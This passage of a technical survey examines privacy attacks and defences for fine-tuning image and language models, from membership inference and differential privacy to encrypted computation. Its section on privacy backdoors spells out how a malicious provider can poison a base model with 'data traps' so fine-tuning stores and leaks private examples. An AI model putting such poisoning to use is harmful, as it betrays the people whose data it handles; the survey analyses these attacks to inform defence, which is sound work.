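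*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA's protection as meaningful but cites research that found LoRA was not a robust defence when the models had to perform equally well. The paper's own attack identified 4.8% of the texts used to train a rank-32 adapter, with false alarms limited to 1%.

This kind of attack may also be the main risk to individual sketches in FedGAI, the system that exchanges discriminators between fashion designers. A discriminator learns to recognise the designer's sketches, so someone who already had a sketch could check whether the discriminator rated it unusually highly. FineXtract works by steering generation, so it wouldn't work on a discriminator, which can't generate drawings.

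### Data from earlier rounds of training

A model can also leak material it learned before its latest round of tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught language models to associate people's names with their email addresses, using records from the energy company Enron. After further training on Wikipedia text, the models were less likely to give the right address when asked.

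Their attack, ReGap, makes some of those addresses easier to recover. The attacker asks the model for email addresses, keeps the answers the model gives the highest probability, and trains a new LoRA adapter on them. Many of these answers may be wrong, but the training returns the model to the task of matching names with addresses. Across six models, recovery of the 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

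The recovered data comes from the model's earlier training, not from the adapter's training set, which the attacker made up. In one comparison, the researchers added the same adapters to two versions of a model. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the version that had already been trained on the addresses and did not rise in the version that had not.

The risk for a designer therefore comes from releasing a complete model after several rounds of tuning. A studio might tune a language model on one client's confidential notes, then on public text, and assume the second round erased the notes. Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that assumption. But they tested email addresses, which often follow from a person's name. Recovery was much weaker when the pairs were random, and also after training designed to make the model forget.

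### Base models that store what they learn

In the attacks so far, the designer starts with an untampered base model. A malicious provider could instead prepare the base model so that fine-tuning writes private examples into its weights. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) call the parts of the model that do this "data traps".

The simplest trap is a single unit in a network, which calculates:

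h = max(0, w · x + b)

The attacker chooses the weights w and the bias b so that h is 0 for almost every input. When a private example x̂ does activate the unit, an ordinary training step changes both:

w′ = w − ηg x̂
b′ = b − ηg

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient at the unit. The attacker knows the original w and b, so anyone who gives the attacker the tuned weights also gives away the example:

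x̂ = (w − w′) / (b − b′)

If x̂ is (0.2, 0.9) and ηg is 5, the weights fall by 1.0 and 4.5, and the bias falls by 5. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives 0.2 and 0.9, which recovers x̂.

Once a trap has stored an example, it must stop updating, or later examples would overwrite the stored one. The training step that stores x̂ also lowers the value inside the unit for a new input x by ηg(x̂ · x + 1). Feng and Tramèr arrange the network so that g is usually large and positive. When it is, the value is negative for every later input, so the unit outputs 0 and further training leaves it unchanged. A trap can fail if the model already classifies the example correctly, and it can store a blend of two examples that arrive together.

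Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small image classifier, and most of the pictures they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. They also built traps into two larger models, BERT for text and ViT for images, and recovered dozens of training examples. The ViT traps stored a small greyscale version of each picture.

These models were classifiers, and the victim fine-tuned all their weights. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA to future work. Because LoRA freezes the base weights, a trap in those weights couldn't store anything, but an attacker might find a way to store examples in the adapter. MineGrad, the attack described earlier, already combines an altered base model with an altered adapter to recover private text from the adapter's gradients.

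In *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models*, Wen and colleagues (2024) altered a base model so that its error on chosen examples was abnormal. This made it easier to tell which of those examples were in the private training set a victim later used to fine-tune the model. The attacker must already have the examples but needs only to query the fine-tuned model. Ran and colleagues describe a similar attack on language models, called PreCurious.

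All these attacks work only if the designer uses the tampered model. The fingerprint check described earlier would catch a tampered copy, but not a trap that the developer built in. Offsite-tuning is a particular concern because the provider supplies the layers and receives them back after tuning.

### Training against an attacker

Designers can reduce some of these leaks during training. For language models, Ran and colleagues recommend dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each step. Switching off 95% lowered the best attack's AUC by up to 0.154 and had little effect on performance. For image models, Wu and colleagues blanked out a square in each training picture. This reduced FineXtract's recovery from 35% to 8%, but the pictures the tuned model generated showed similar damage.

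Luo and colleagues built a defence against membership inference into the training itself. Their method, SMP-LoRA, trains an attack network alongside the adapter. At each step, the attack network learns to tell training pictures from outside ones by the size of the model's errors, and the adapter then learns to draw well while making that harder. The adapter minimises:

loss = L / (1 − λG + δ)

L is the ordinary training loss, G measures how well the attack network is doing, λ sets the weight on privacy, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. G is 0 for a perfect attack and about −0.69 for one that guesses. With λ = 1 and an ordinary loss of 0.10, the total loss is 0.10 against a perfect attack and 0.059 against a guessing one, so training favors adapters that make the attack less accurate.

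An earlier version added G to the loss instead of dividing by it. That version also stopped the attack, but training was unstable and the pictures were poor. On the Pokémon set, its FID was 2.10, compared with 0.20 for ordinary LoRA and 0.32 for SMP-LoRA.

| Training pictures | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, SMP-LoRA | Found at 5% false alarms, LoRA | Found at 5% false alarms, SMP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
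| Pokémon | 82% | 52% | 4% | 4% |
| Faces, small set | 92% | 56% | 81% | 17% |
| Animal faces, larger set | 88% | 56% | 85% | 12% |

The attack's overall success fell close to that of guessing. But with false alarms limited to 5%, it still found 17% of the faces in the small set, more than three times what guessing would find. The attack could therefore still identify a particular commission that a designer wanted to keep private.

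SMP-LoRA also lacks the mathematical guarantee that differentially private training provides. It helped against two other membership attacks that Luo and colleagues tried, but they did not test it against FineXtract or Yao's encoder, and a future attack might be more effective. An adapter that doesn't reveal which pictures it was trained on may still draw an unreleased product on request, and if it works as intended, it will still draw in the designer's style.

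## Adding noise, and what differential privacy then guarantees

Unlike SMP-LoRA, differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on privacy loss that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. It requires adding random noise, and a strong limit may need so much that the model stops being useful. Most recent defences for split models provide weaker assurance, because they alter the messages and then test only against known attacks.

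### What epsilon limits

Suppose a program M takes a set of pictures D, uses some randomness and releases a result, such as a trained adapter. M is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two sets D and D′ that differ in one picture, and for any group of results S:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

Adding or removing one picture can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0, no one can learn anything about any single picture from the result. A common looser version lets the probability exceed this limit by a tiny number δ, which roughly means that the limit may fail with probability δ.

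In the local form, the designer's device adds noise to each message before sending it. The limit then applies to any two possible inputs x and x′, however different they are. This suits a designer who doesn't trust the provider, but it is very demanding, because a sketch of a coat and a photograph of a ferry would have to produce almost the same range of messages.

Epsilon also limits how certain an attacker can become. Suppose a server thinks it equally likely that a sketch has a logo on the sleeve or doesn't. After one message, its certainty can be at most:

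e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Greatest possible certainty, starting from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These are ceilings, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at ε = 8 the ceiling is so high that the guarantee alone provides little assurance. The ceiling is lower when the attacker's guess starts out unlikely. An attacker who initially gives a guess a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right could become at most 75% certain of it at ε = 8, and at most 0.27% certain at ε = 1.

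Epsilons also add up across messages. If a device sends ten messages about the same sketch, each with ε = 1, the simplest calculation gives a total of 10. Training uses each picture many times, so a low epsilon per message can become a high total by the end of training.

### A weaker promise for text

Full local privacy would make every word look almost like every other word, which would leave a language model with little to work with. Researchers therefore often use a distance-based version, called d_χ-privacy:

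ln(P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y]) ≤ ε × d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, such as the embeddings of two words. The protection weakens as this distance grows. At ε = 10, an attacker choosing between two words can be at most 73% certain if the words are 0.1 apart, but up to 99.995% certain if they are 1 apart. The noise might hide whether a designer wrote "khaki" or "olive", but not whether they wrote "khaki" or "ferry". The meaning of ε also depends on the unit of distance, so an ε of 10 here is not comparable to an ε of 10 in ordinary differential privacy.

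*PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to split fine-tuning. The device usually runs the first three layers of a language model. For each token, it then calculates a shift that makes the activation less like those of the token's nearest neighbours and more like those of tokens three steps away (neighbours of neighbours of neighbours). It draws random noise centred on that shift and adds it to the activation.

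The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. "Attack success" refers to attempts to recover the text.

| ε | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

At the strongest setting, PrivTune cut attack success by about 90% and lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. That is a good result if the attacks were strong enough to test it fairly.

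PrivTune's mathematical guarantee is doubtful because Liu and colleagues assert that it keeps the protection of d_χ-privacy but don't prove it. The usual proof requires the same noise distribution for every input, but in PrivTune both the centre and the spread of the noise depend on the private token. If one word gets noise with twice the spread of another's, an extreme result is far more likely to come from the first word, and the ratio in the privacy formula has no upper limit. The published formula for the spread also contradicts its description, giving important words more noise instead of less.

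The measurements also have a weakness, because Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how PrivTune works. When they tested a smaller model using only the calculated shift, with no random noise, attack success fell from 79.8% to 12.6%, almost as low as the 11.8% they got with random noise alone. Yet they warn that an attacker could reverse-engineer a shift with no randomness in it. Their tests evidently can't show whether the protection is reversible, so a low success rate is weak evidence that PrivTune would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

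### Removing the most useful numbers

Plain noise tends to either protect too little of the text or ruin the model's answers. Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise to the activations of Qwen3-30B. At a variance of 0.1, 96.9% of the tokens their attack recovered were still correct, compared with 8.7% at a variance of 1. They also had GPT-4o score answers from the smallest Qwen3 model from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 2.64 to 0.54 over the same increase in noise.

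Their own defence, PriPert, sets some of the numbers in each activation to zero. It uses gradients to estimate how errors in the activation would affect the attacker's reconstruction, then zeroes the numbers that would distort the reconstruction most. The usual method zeroes the smallest numbers, which affect the model least.

The table compares the two methods on general questions put to Qwen3-30B. Precision is the share of recovered tokens that were correct, and the answer score is GPT-4o's average rating for accuracy and completeness, out of 4.

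| Numbers set to zero | Precision, smallest removed | Precision, PriPert | Answer score, smallest removed | Answer score, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 92.67% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 97.38% | 47.80% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 45.83% | 19.45% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

PriPert did better on both measures at every setting, but more privacy still meant worse answers. Compared with removing a tenth of the numbers, removing half roughly halved the attacker's precision and lowered the answer score by one point. Patients' messages to doctors were harder to protect, with 54% precision at the same setting. Fan and Wang suggest that rare medical terms are easier to recover because few other words have similar embeddings. A designer's names for fabrics and fastenings might be easier to recover for the same reason.

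Fan and Wang also present a theorem that if the device changes an activation by μ, an attacker who inverts the result gets an embedding at least μ/C away from the true one, where C measures how sharply the device's layers respond to a change in their input. This guarantees a minimum for one kind of error, but it isn't differential privacy, which would limit how well the attacker could tell two inputs apart.

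They then conclude that the attacker can't find the right token once the error exceeds half the distance to the nearest other token. That doesn't follow, because the direction of the error also matters. If the true token is at 0 on a line and the only other token is at 2, a reconstruction at −1.5 has an error of 1.5, which is more than half the distance between the tokens, but 0 is still the closest token.

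A server could also adapt its attack to PriPert by ignoring the positions that the device sets to zero. Fan and Wang argue that their attack is already adapted because it compares activations by cosine similarity, which they describe as insensitive to zeros. But cosine similarity divides by the full length of each activation, so zeroing a position can change the score. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). The right guess scores only 0.6, while a wrong guess that produces (3, 0) scores 1, so the attack picks the wrong one. A server that ignored the zeroed position would not rule out the right guess. The device sends the remaining numbers unchanged, and there are hundreds of them for each token, so they could be enough to check a guess. Fan and Wang did not report testing an attack that ignores the zeroed positions.

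Wang and colleagues also set numbers to zero, but they do so in Stable Diffusion with a dropout layer, which chooses the numbers at random. Before training starts, the device simulates an attack by training a small network to reconstruct the designer's pictures from the activations at the cut layer. How well this network succeeds determines what share of each picture's latent the device will drop, so the defence can adjust to different cut layers.

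Wang and colleagues report that the defence reduced the risk of reconstruction and lengthened training by only 1.8% to 4%. Of the defences they compared, it had the smallest effect on how well the finished pictures matched their prompts. They measured the protection against reconstruction but did not prove it. The self-attack is a hard test in one respect, because the device trains it on the pictures that need protection. But it is only one attack, and its failure doesn't limit what a search might recover.

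Repetition could also weaken random dropout. Suppose the device drops a new random 90% of a Stable Diffusion latent's 16,384 numbers at each step and uses each picture 100 times, as in the DreamBooth tests described earlier. The chance that a particular number never contributes to a message is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A server that could work out which messages came from the same picture might combine them to fill most of the gaps.

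### A disguise with a matching correction

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why plain noise works badly for fine-tuning language models. Even in a U-shaped split, the server has a copy of the final layers, so it can finish the calculation and read the predicted next words, which closely match the private text. Noise that ruins these predictions also ruins the training, because the training is meant to improve them.

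Their system, PrivPair, tries to avoid this conflict with two small networks that stay on the device. The first disguises the activation s before the device sends it:

s′ = s + h₁(s)

The server runs its layers on s′ and returns r′. The second network then corrects the result, using the device's knowledge of the disguise:

r̂ = r′ + h₂(r′, s′ − s)

The aim is for r̂ to be close to what the server would have returned for the original s. The device trains both networks on public conversations, rewarding the first network for making the server's own predictions wrong and the second for correcting them.

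The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned to sort customers' requests to a bank. Text recovery measures the overlap in individual words between the original text and the text recovered by BiSR, the attack that combines activations and gradients. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The model's accuracy before tuning was 54.3%.

| Defence | Text recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
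| None | 0.97 | 70.9% |
| Distance-based noise on the embeddings | 0.96 | 62.4% |
| Gaussian noise on the activations | 0.97 | 52.5% |
| PrivPair | 0.08 | 66.4% |

Gaussian noise cancelled the whole benefit of tuning and did nothing to stop the attack, while PrivPair stopped most of the attack and kept most of the benefit. Across four models and three datasets, the highest text-recovery score against PrivPair was 0.27, for conversations about mental health, compared with 0.996 for the same attack on the same model without a defence. PrivPair reduced accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on the two tasks that involved sorting requests. Training took about 40% longer, mostly because the device has to train the two networks first.

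Jin and colleagues prove results about whether the model will learn, but their evidence for privacy is only experimental. Their test of BiSR also favours the defence, because they trained its decoder on ordinary activations, not disguised ones. They reason that the server can't collect disguised activations paired with known text, since the disguising network never leaves the device.

The training procedure seems to supply such examples. To train the two networks, the device needs the outputs of the server's layers for both s and s′, computed from the same public text. If the server runs those layers, it receives both versions. It can recover the public text from s with the attacks in the earlier section, then use the pairs to train a decoder for s′. The device also retrains the networks from time to time, which would give the server new pairs. Jin and colleagues did not test this kind of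 attack, so PrivPair's low scores may not hold against a server that trains on these pairs.

### Noise that the server already knows

A diffusion model adds noise to every training picture anyway. In the ControlNet system described earlier, Yao argues that this noise can itself provide local differential privacy. The noisy latent at step t is:

z_t = √(1 − β_t) z₀ + √β_t n

Here z₀ is the picture's latent, n is random noise with a variance of 1, and β_t sets how much of the result is noise. Dividing by √(1 − β_t) gives the original latent plus noise with a variance of β_t / (1 − β_t). A standard formula for Gaussian noise says that ε-privacy, with a small failure probability δ, needs a variance of H/ε², where:

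H = 2 ln(1.25/δ) × α²

The sensitivity α is the greatest possible distance between two latents. Yao sets the two variances equal and solves for ε:

ε = √(H × (1 − β_t) / β_t)

More noise therefore means a smaller ε, and Yao proposes training only on steps that are noisy enough to meet a chosen limit.

With realistic numbers, this achieves little. Suppose δ is 0.00001. The 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent have a variance of about 1 each, so two unrelated latents are typically about √(2 × 16,384), or 181, apart. Using 181 for α makes H about 769,000. This favours the method, because α should be the greatest distance. When half of the noisy latent's variance is noise, ε is then about 877. To bring ε down to 8, β_t would have to be above 0.9999, which would leave almost nothing of the picture to learn from. The standard proof of the Gaussian formula also covers only ε below 1.

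A more basic problem is that differential privacy assumes the attacker doesn't know the noise. Yao acknowledges that the server knows both the step and the noise, which is the training label. The server can therefore subtract the noise, which removes the guarantee whatever value of ε the formula gives.

Yao's answer is a secret activation function. The device passes x, the sum of the noisy latent and the encoded control image, through this formula before sending it:

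y = |x| × 2 / (1 + e^(−x)) + δ′

The offset δ′ is a random number that the device draws once, before training, and never reveals. (Yao writes it as δ, but it has nothing to do with the failure probability.)

The first part of the formula hides some information because different inputs can give the same output. For example, 0.44, −1 and −1.6 all give about 0.54. But an output above about 0.56 can come from only one positive input and no negative ones, so a server that has the formula and the offset can recover many of the larger values exactly.

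The server can also estimate the offset easily. The first part of the formula is never negative and equals 0 when x is 0, so the smallest value the server receives over many messages will be close to δ′. The server can also cancel the offset without estimating it, by subtracting one message from another. Noise that the device draws once and reuses can't give each message the protection that differential privacy requires. The function may confuse a decoder trained on ordinary activations, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, which was lost because the server knows the noise.

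### What attackers recovered from defended systems

Politis and Pappas also tested several simple defences on GPT-2. In one, called secret mixup, the device blends three parts of each true activation with one part of an activation from an earlier batch, and keeps secret which earlier activation it used.

Attackers still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens. They reconstructed at most 1.5% of whole passages perfectly, but a passage with one wrong word in ten is usually still readable. They recovered 48% to 66% of names (67% to 97% without the defence) and 94% to 97% of numbers. In a designer's notes, these could include a client's name and a launch date. The defence also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 27% to 32%.

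Heavy noise worked better against a weaker attack. Politis and Pappas added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 to activations from code, Wikipedia articles and dialogue. A simple decoder recovered 77% to 90% of the tokens without noise and 10% to 55% with it. Dialogue remained the most exposed. A noise level of 0.1 had almost no effect.

Another defence passed the test by using a fixed random projection to reduce each activation from 768 numbers to 64. The decoder then recovered less than 1% of the tokens, but this is weak evidence that the projection protects them. The model had barely learned anything, with an error between 7.4 and 7.8 after 500 training steps, compared with about 4.4 for an undefended model. The attacker also didn't know about the projection.

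Politis and Pappas measured how much such knowledge can matter in a separate test of other compression methods. These methods sent 64, 128 or 256 numbers instead of 768, and the attacker used a copy of the compressor to search for text that would produce the same compressed message. The attacker recovered about half of the tokens when the device ran six layers, and 19% to 69% across all possible cuts. Shrinking a message removes information, but enough may remain for an attacker who knows how the device shrank it to recover text. Designers should be especially cautious about defences, such as PrivTune and PrivPair, whose published tests assume that the server lacks that kind of knowledge.

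### Noise while training an adapter

Noise can also protect the finished adapter, which matters if the designer uploads or publishes it. The standard method changes the way training uses gradients. At each step, the program calculates a separate gradient g_i for each picture and shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. This prevents one unusual picture from having a large effect. The program then adds up the gradients, adds random noise and divides by the number of pictures, n:

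average = (Σ shortened g_i + σC × noise) / n

The number σ sets the strength of the noise, which has to hide the largest contribution one picture could make, C, however many pictures there are. Averaging over n pictures reduces the size of the noise to σC/n. For a company with 10,000 pictures, that is 0.0001 σC, but for a designer tuning a model on ten sketches, it is 0.1 σC, or 1,000 times as much.

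The number of trained weights makes this worse, because the program adds noise to every one of them. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, d, while the useful part of the average can't be longer than C. The number of steps matters too. For 1,000 steps that each use all the pictures, a standard calculation gives σ ≈ 22 for a total ε of 8 and a δ of 0.00001. The noise from different steps partly cancels out, so over the whole run its length, compared with the greatest possible useful change, is about:

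noise ratio = 22 × √d / (n × √1000)

The table applies this to the LoRA matrices from the first section and to textual inversion, which learns a single embedding of 768 numbers.

| What the designer trains | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA at rank 16, one matrix (131,072 weights) | 25 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| LoRA at rank 1, one matrix (8,192 weights) | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.0063 |
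| One embedding (768 numbers) | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.0019 |

A ratio of 25 means that the random change to the weights is at least 25 times as long as the useful one. Learning is still possible, because the noise spreads over every direction and only a little of it opposes the useful change. But the random changes in the other directions can spoil the pictures. A real adapter covers many matrices, so its ratio would be higher.

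The table suggests that a designer could lower the ratio a great deal by training on 100 pictures instead of ten, or by training fewer numbers. Training a single embedding on 100 drawings would bring it down to 0.19, although an embedding can hold much less of a style than an adapter. These are rough estimates, not test results. They fit Yao's experiments with shared LoRA adapters, mentioned in the previous section, in which noise stopped the attack only when it also spoiled the tuned model.

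Even a successful guarantee limits only what the adapter reveals about any one picture, which is less than a designer might expect. It does directly address membership inference. If false alarms are limited to 5%, an attack on an adapter with ε = 1 can identify at most about 14% of the training pictures. SMP-LoRA, which has no guarantee, held a known attack to 17% on the small set of faces. At ε = 8, the theoretical limit is above 99.9%, so the designer would again be relying on real attacks being weak. A low ε for each picture would also limit how well attacks such as FineXtract could recover a particular training image.

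Differential privacy would do much less to hide something that appears in every picture. If all ten training sketches show the same unreleased coat, an ε of 1 for each sketch becomes an ε of 10 for the coat, which allows an attacker to go from even odds to 99.995% certainty. The designer could demand an ε of 0.1 for each sketch, but noise that strong would probably prevent the adapter from learning to draw the coat.

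## Encrypted computation and trusted hardware

Noise protects a message by distorting it, which also distorts what the model has to work with. Encryption can hide the message while still letting the server compute on it almost exactly, but this takes a lot of time or network traffic. Trusted hardware is much faster because the server processes unencrypted data, though only inside a sealed area of the chip.

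### Multiplying numbers the server can't read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. In the simplest version, the device hides a number m with a secret key s, a random mask a and a small error e. It sends a and the result b:

b = a × s + e + Δ × m

Δ is a scaling factor that makes the message much larger than the error. The arithmetic wraps around at a limit q, as a clock does at 12.

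Suppose q is 1,000, Δ is 100, the key is 7 and the message is 3. With a mask of 58 and an error of 2, b is 406 + 2 + 300, or 708. To multiply the message by a weight of 2, the server doubles the two numbers it received, 58 and 708, and gets 116 and 416, because 1,416 wraps around to 416. The device then calculates 416 − 116 × 7 = −396, which wraps around to 604. Dividing by 100 gives 6.04, which rounds to 6, the correct answer.

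The error has doubled from 2 to 4. If it grows beyond half of Δ, the device will round to the wrong answer, so a scheme has to limit how much calculation it does before decryption. Real schemes also use far longer keys, which nobody could guess.

Homomorphic encryption can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known weights, which is enough for matrix multiplication. But a language model also uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Homomorphic encryption can only approximate these functions, and the approximations are slow and imprecise.

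### LoRA tuning on encrypted activations

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) avoid those approximations by computing the difficult functions on the device. They split the LoRA formula, y = Wx + BAx, between the device and the server. The device encrypts the activation x, and the server multiplies it by the base weights W. The device then decrypts Wx, adds BAx from its private adapter and encrypts the result again for the next layer.

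The device also calculates attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others, and the activation function in each layer. During training, gradients follow a similar path in reverse, and the device updates the adapter. The server receives neither the adapter's inputs nor its outputs in readable form, so unlike PrivateLoRA's server, it can't solve for the adapter.

The test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and a laptop graphics card as the server. One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 216 seconds per token. In a separate test without encryption, Frery and colleagues tuned the model for 2,500 steps. With encryption, that many steps would take about 100 days, even at 16 tokens per step. The researchers suggest dividing the work among many servers, but processing one token per second would require more than 200 servers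 like theirs.

Encryption requires whole numbers, so the system rounds activations and weights to 8 bits. With a separate scale for each token and each column of weights, rounding raised the final perplexity only slightly, from 1.2381 at full precision to 1.2391. Frery and colleagues ran that comparison without encryption. They compared encrypted and unencrypted training for only the first five steps, where the errors almost matched.

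The traffic is manageable. The paper's estimate of 267 kB for one matrix and 16 tokens counts only half of each reply, and the message sizes given elsewhere add up to 373 kB. A full step involves more than 200 such exchanges, some larger, so the total is probably around 140 MB. A 100-megabit connection could carry that in about 11 seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the server's calculations.

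Frery and colleagues assume that the base weights are public, and their method would not keep them secret. The device knows x and learns Wx. If W has 2,048 columns, the device could estimate it from the results for at least 2,048 independent inputs, using the same algebra that exposes PrivateLoRA's adapter. Any customer who kept the replies could therefore copy a provider's closed model.

The remaining case is open models that are too large for the designer's hardware. The model in the test was not that large, since the laptop graphics card acting as the server could probably have tuned it without encryption.

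### Where the 79 days came from

In the ControlNet paper discussed earlier, Yao dismisses encryption for image models because generating a picture would take 79.19 days, compared with 35 seconds on a data-centre graphics card without encryption. Chen, Gan and colleagues estimated the 79.19 days in *Privacy-Preserving Diffusion Model Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), but did not run the full calculation.

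They timed one small matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. It took 0.12 seconds unencrypted and 932 seconds encrypted, about 7,800 times as long. They then multiplied the time Stable Diffusion's network needs for one picture by the same ratio.

| Calculation | In the clear | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| One small matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 0.12 seconds | 932 seconds |
| Network's work for one picture, ordinary processor | 881 seconds | 79.19 days (estimate) |
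| Network's work for one picture, graphics card | Not given | 5.72 days (estimate) |

Yao compares an encrypted calculation on a slow processor with an unencrypted one on a fast graphics card, which makes encryption look about 195,000 times slower. On the same processor, encryption is an estimated 7,800 times slower, which is still far too slow for design work. This estimate also leaves out the extra computation and accumulated errors from approximating functions such as softmax.

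Chen and colleagues report that their own system, HE-Diffusion, takes minutes and produces almost the same pictures as the ordinary model, but it does so by leaving the network unencrypted. The device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to the server, which runs the rest without encryption. Encryption covers only the short calculation that removes the predicted noise from the latent at each step, and only the part of the latent that carries most of the picture's information.

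HE-Diffusion is therefore mostly ordinary split inference and has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues assume that the server has the diffusion model's weights, and Wang and colleagues' search attack needed those weights to reconstruct pictures from Stable Diffusion's activations. The server also receives the encoded prompt. To protect it, Chen and colleagues rely on the user keeping the text encoder secret, but Stable Diffusion's usual encoder is public, and a tuned version could not differ too much from it and still work with the rest of the model.

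Encrypted tuning of image models is further from being practical. Many newer image models mostly use the same kind of matrix multiplications as language models, so Frery and colleagues' method could work in principle. But at their speed per token and per parameter, one training step for a 12-billion-parameter model that divides a picture into 4,096 patches would take about 123 days on the laptop card. A data centre could do it much faster, but DreamBooth tuning needs about 1,000 steps.

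### What the November lattice results change

The schemes Frery and Chen used depend on a problem called learning with errors. Without the error e, anyone who knew a few messages and their encrypted versions could work out the key with school algebra. The errors make this extremely hard when the key is long. The problem is equivalent to finding a particular point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

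Both schemes use a structured version, Ring-LWE, for efficiency. It treats a long list of numbers as one polynomial. In Frery and colleagues' system, one encrypted message holds 2,048 numbers, while the unstructured version needs a separate message for each. But the structure might also make the encryption easier to break.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a shortcut that one of its AI models had found. It is an algorithm for a quantum computer, and it solves some structured-lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible as the problems grow. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the running time is roughly:

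time = n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the degree, or the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the number of polynomials in each structured block, and poly(k) is some power of k. If the running time is written as a power of 2 and k is fixed, doubling n from 2,048 to 4,096 increases the exponent by only about 19%. The exponent would double for an attack whose running time grows exponentially with n.

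The attack is far from practical at present. CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no better attack on the main lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

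Those statements are about the standards, and neither CIRG nor NIST assesses homomorphic encryption. The standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, whereas homomorphic encryption usually keeps k fixed and increases n. Frery and colleagues use a degree n of 2,048 and Chen and colleagues use 8,192, both with the simplest structure, k = 1. The new attack gains most as n grows and takes the fewest resources when k is small, so these schemes are closer than the standards to the conditions that favor it.

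That doesn't make them breakable. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only at extremely large degrees, and that the size of the errors and the modulus also matter a lot. An estimate of the computation needed to attack ML-KEM therefore can't safely be applied to a homomorphic scheme with different parameters.

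Experts interpret the result differently. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although he expected the attack to be impractical. In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that much depends on whether someone can increase k more efficiently. The difficulty of increasing k protects the standards more than it protects schemes with k = 1. Goldwasser (2026) is more reassuring in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, and sees the new tools as a way to strengthen encryption. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer but also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

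*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a separate attack that runs on ordinary computers. Smart, a cryptographer, prompted ChatGPT to write it. The attack applies to keys made only of zeros and ones, the kind Frery and colleagues use. But for their kind of noise, it depends on an unproved assumption about the errors. It also relies on a theorem from other recent papers, and Smart does not claim that it is practical.

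For a designer, the main risk is that a provider could store encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, if a suitable quantum computer and a better attack are ever developed. This could matter for an unpublished archive that the designer wants to keep private for decades, but would hardly matter for a coat that goes on sale next spring.

### Splitting each number between two machines

Secure multi-party computation can hide data without relying on lattices. VeilTune uses a form of it that splits every number into two random shares. To share 12 with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, it might give 71 to one machine and 41 to the other. The shares add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, but either share alone could belong to any number.

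To multiply the hidden number by a public weight of 3, each machine multiplies its own share and gets 13 or 23. These add up to 36, the correct answer, and the machines don't need to communicate. Multiplying two hidden numbers, x and y, is harder. A third party called a dealer prepares two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, and gives each machine shares of all three. The machines reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b to each other, then use their shares to calculate:

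xy = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

Suppose x is 5, y is 4, a is 2 and b is 7. Then c is 14, d is 3 and e is −3, so the result is 14 + 21 − 6 − 9, or 20. As long as a and b stay secret, d and e reveal nothing about x and y. A machine that learned a and b from the dealer could add them to d and e to recover x and y, so the protocol is safe only if the dealer colludes with neither side.

Xie and colleagues, whose attack on adapters was described earlier, designed VeilTune to run every part of training on shares, including the gradients and adapter updates. As in that attack, the provider owns the adapter. The data owner runs the lower layers alone and shares their output. The two sides then train the adapter together, and only the provider receives the finished version.

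The table gives VeilTune's accuracy on four classification tasks, with 16 training examples per category.

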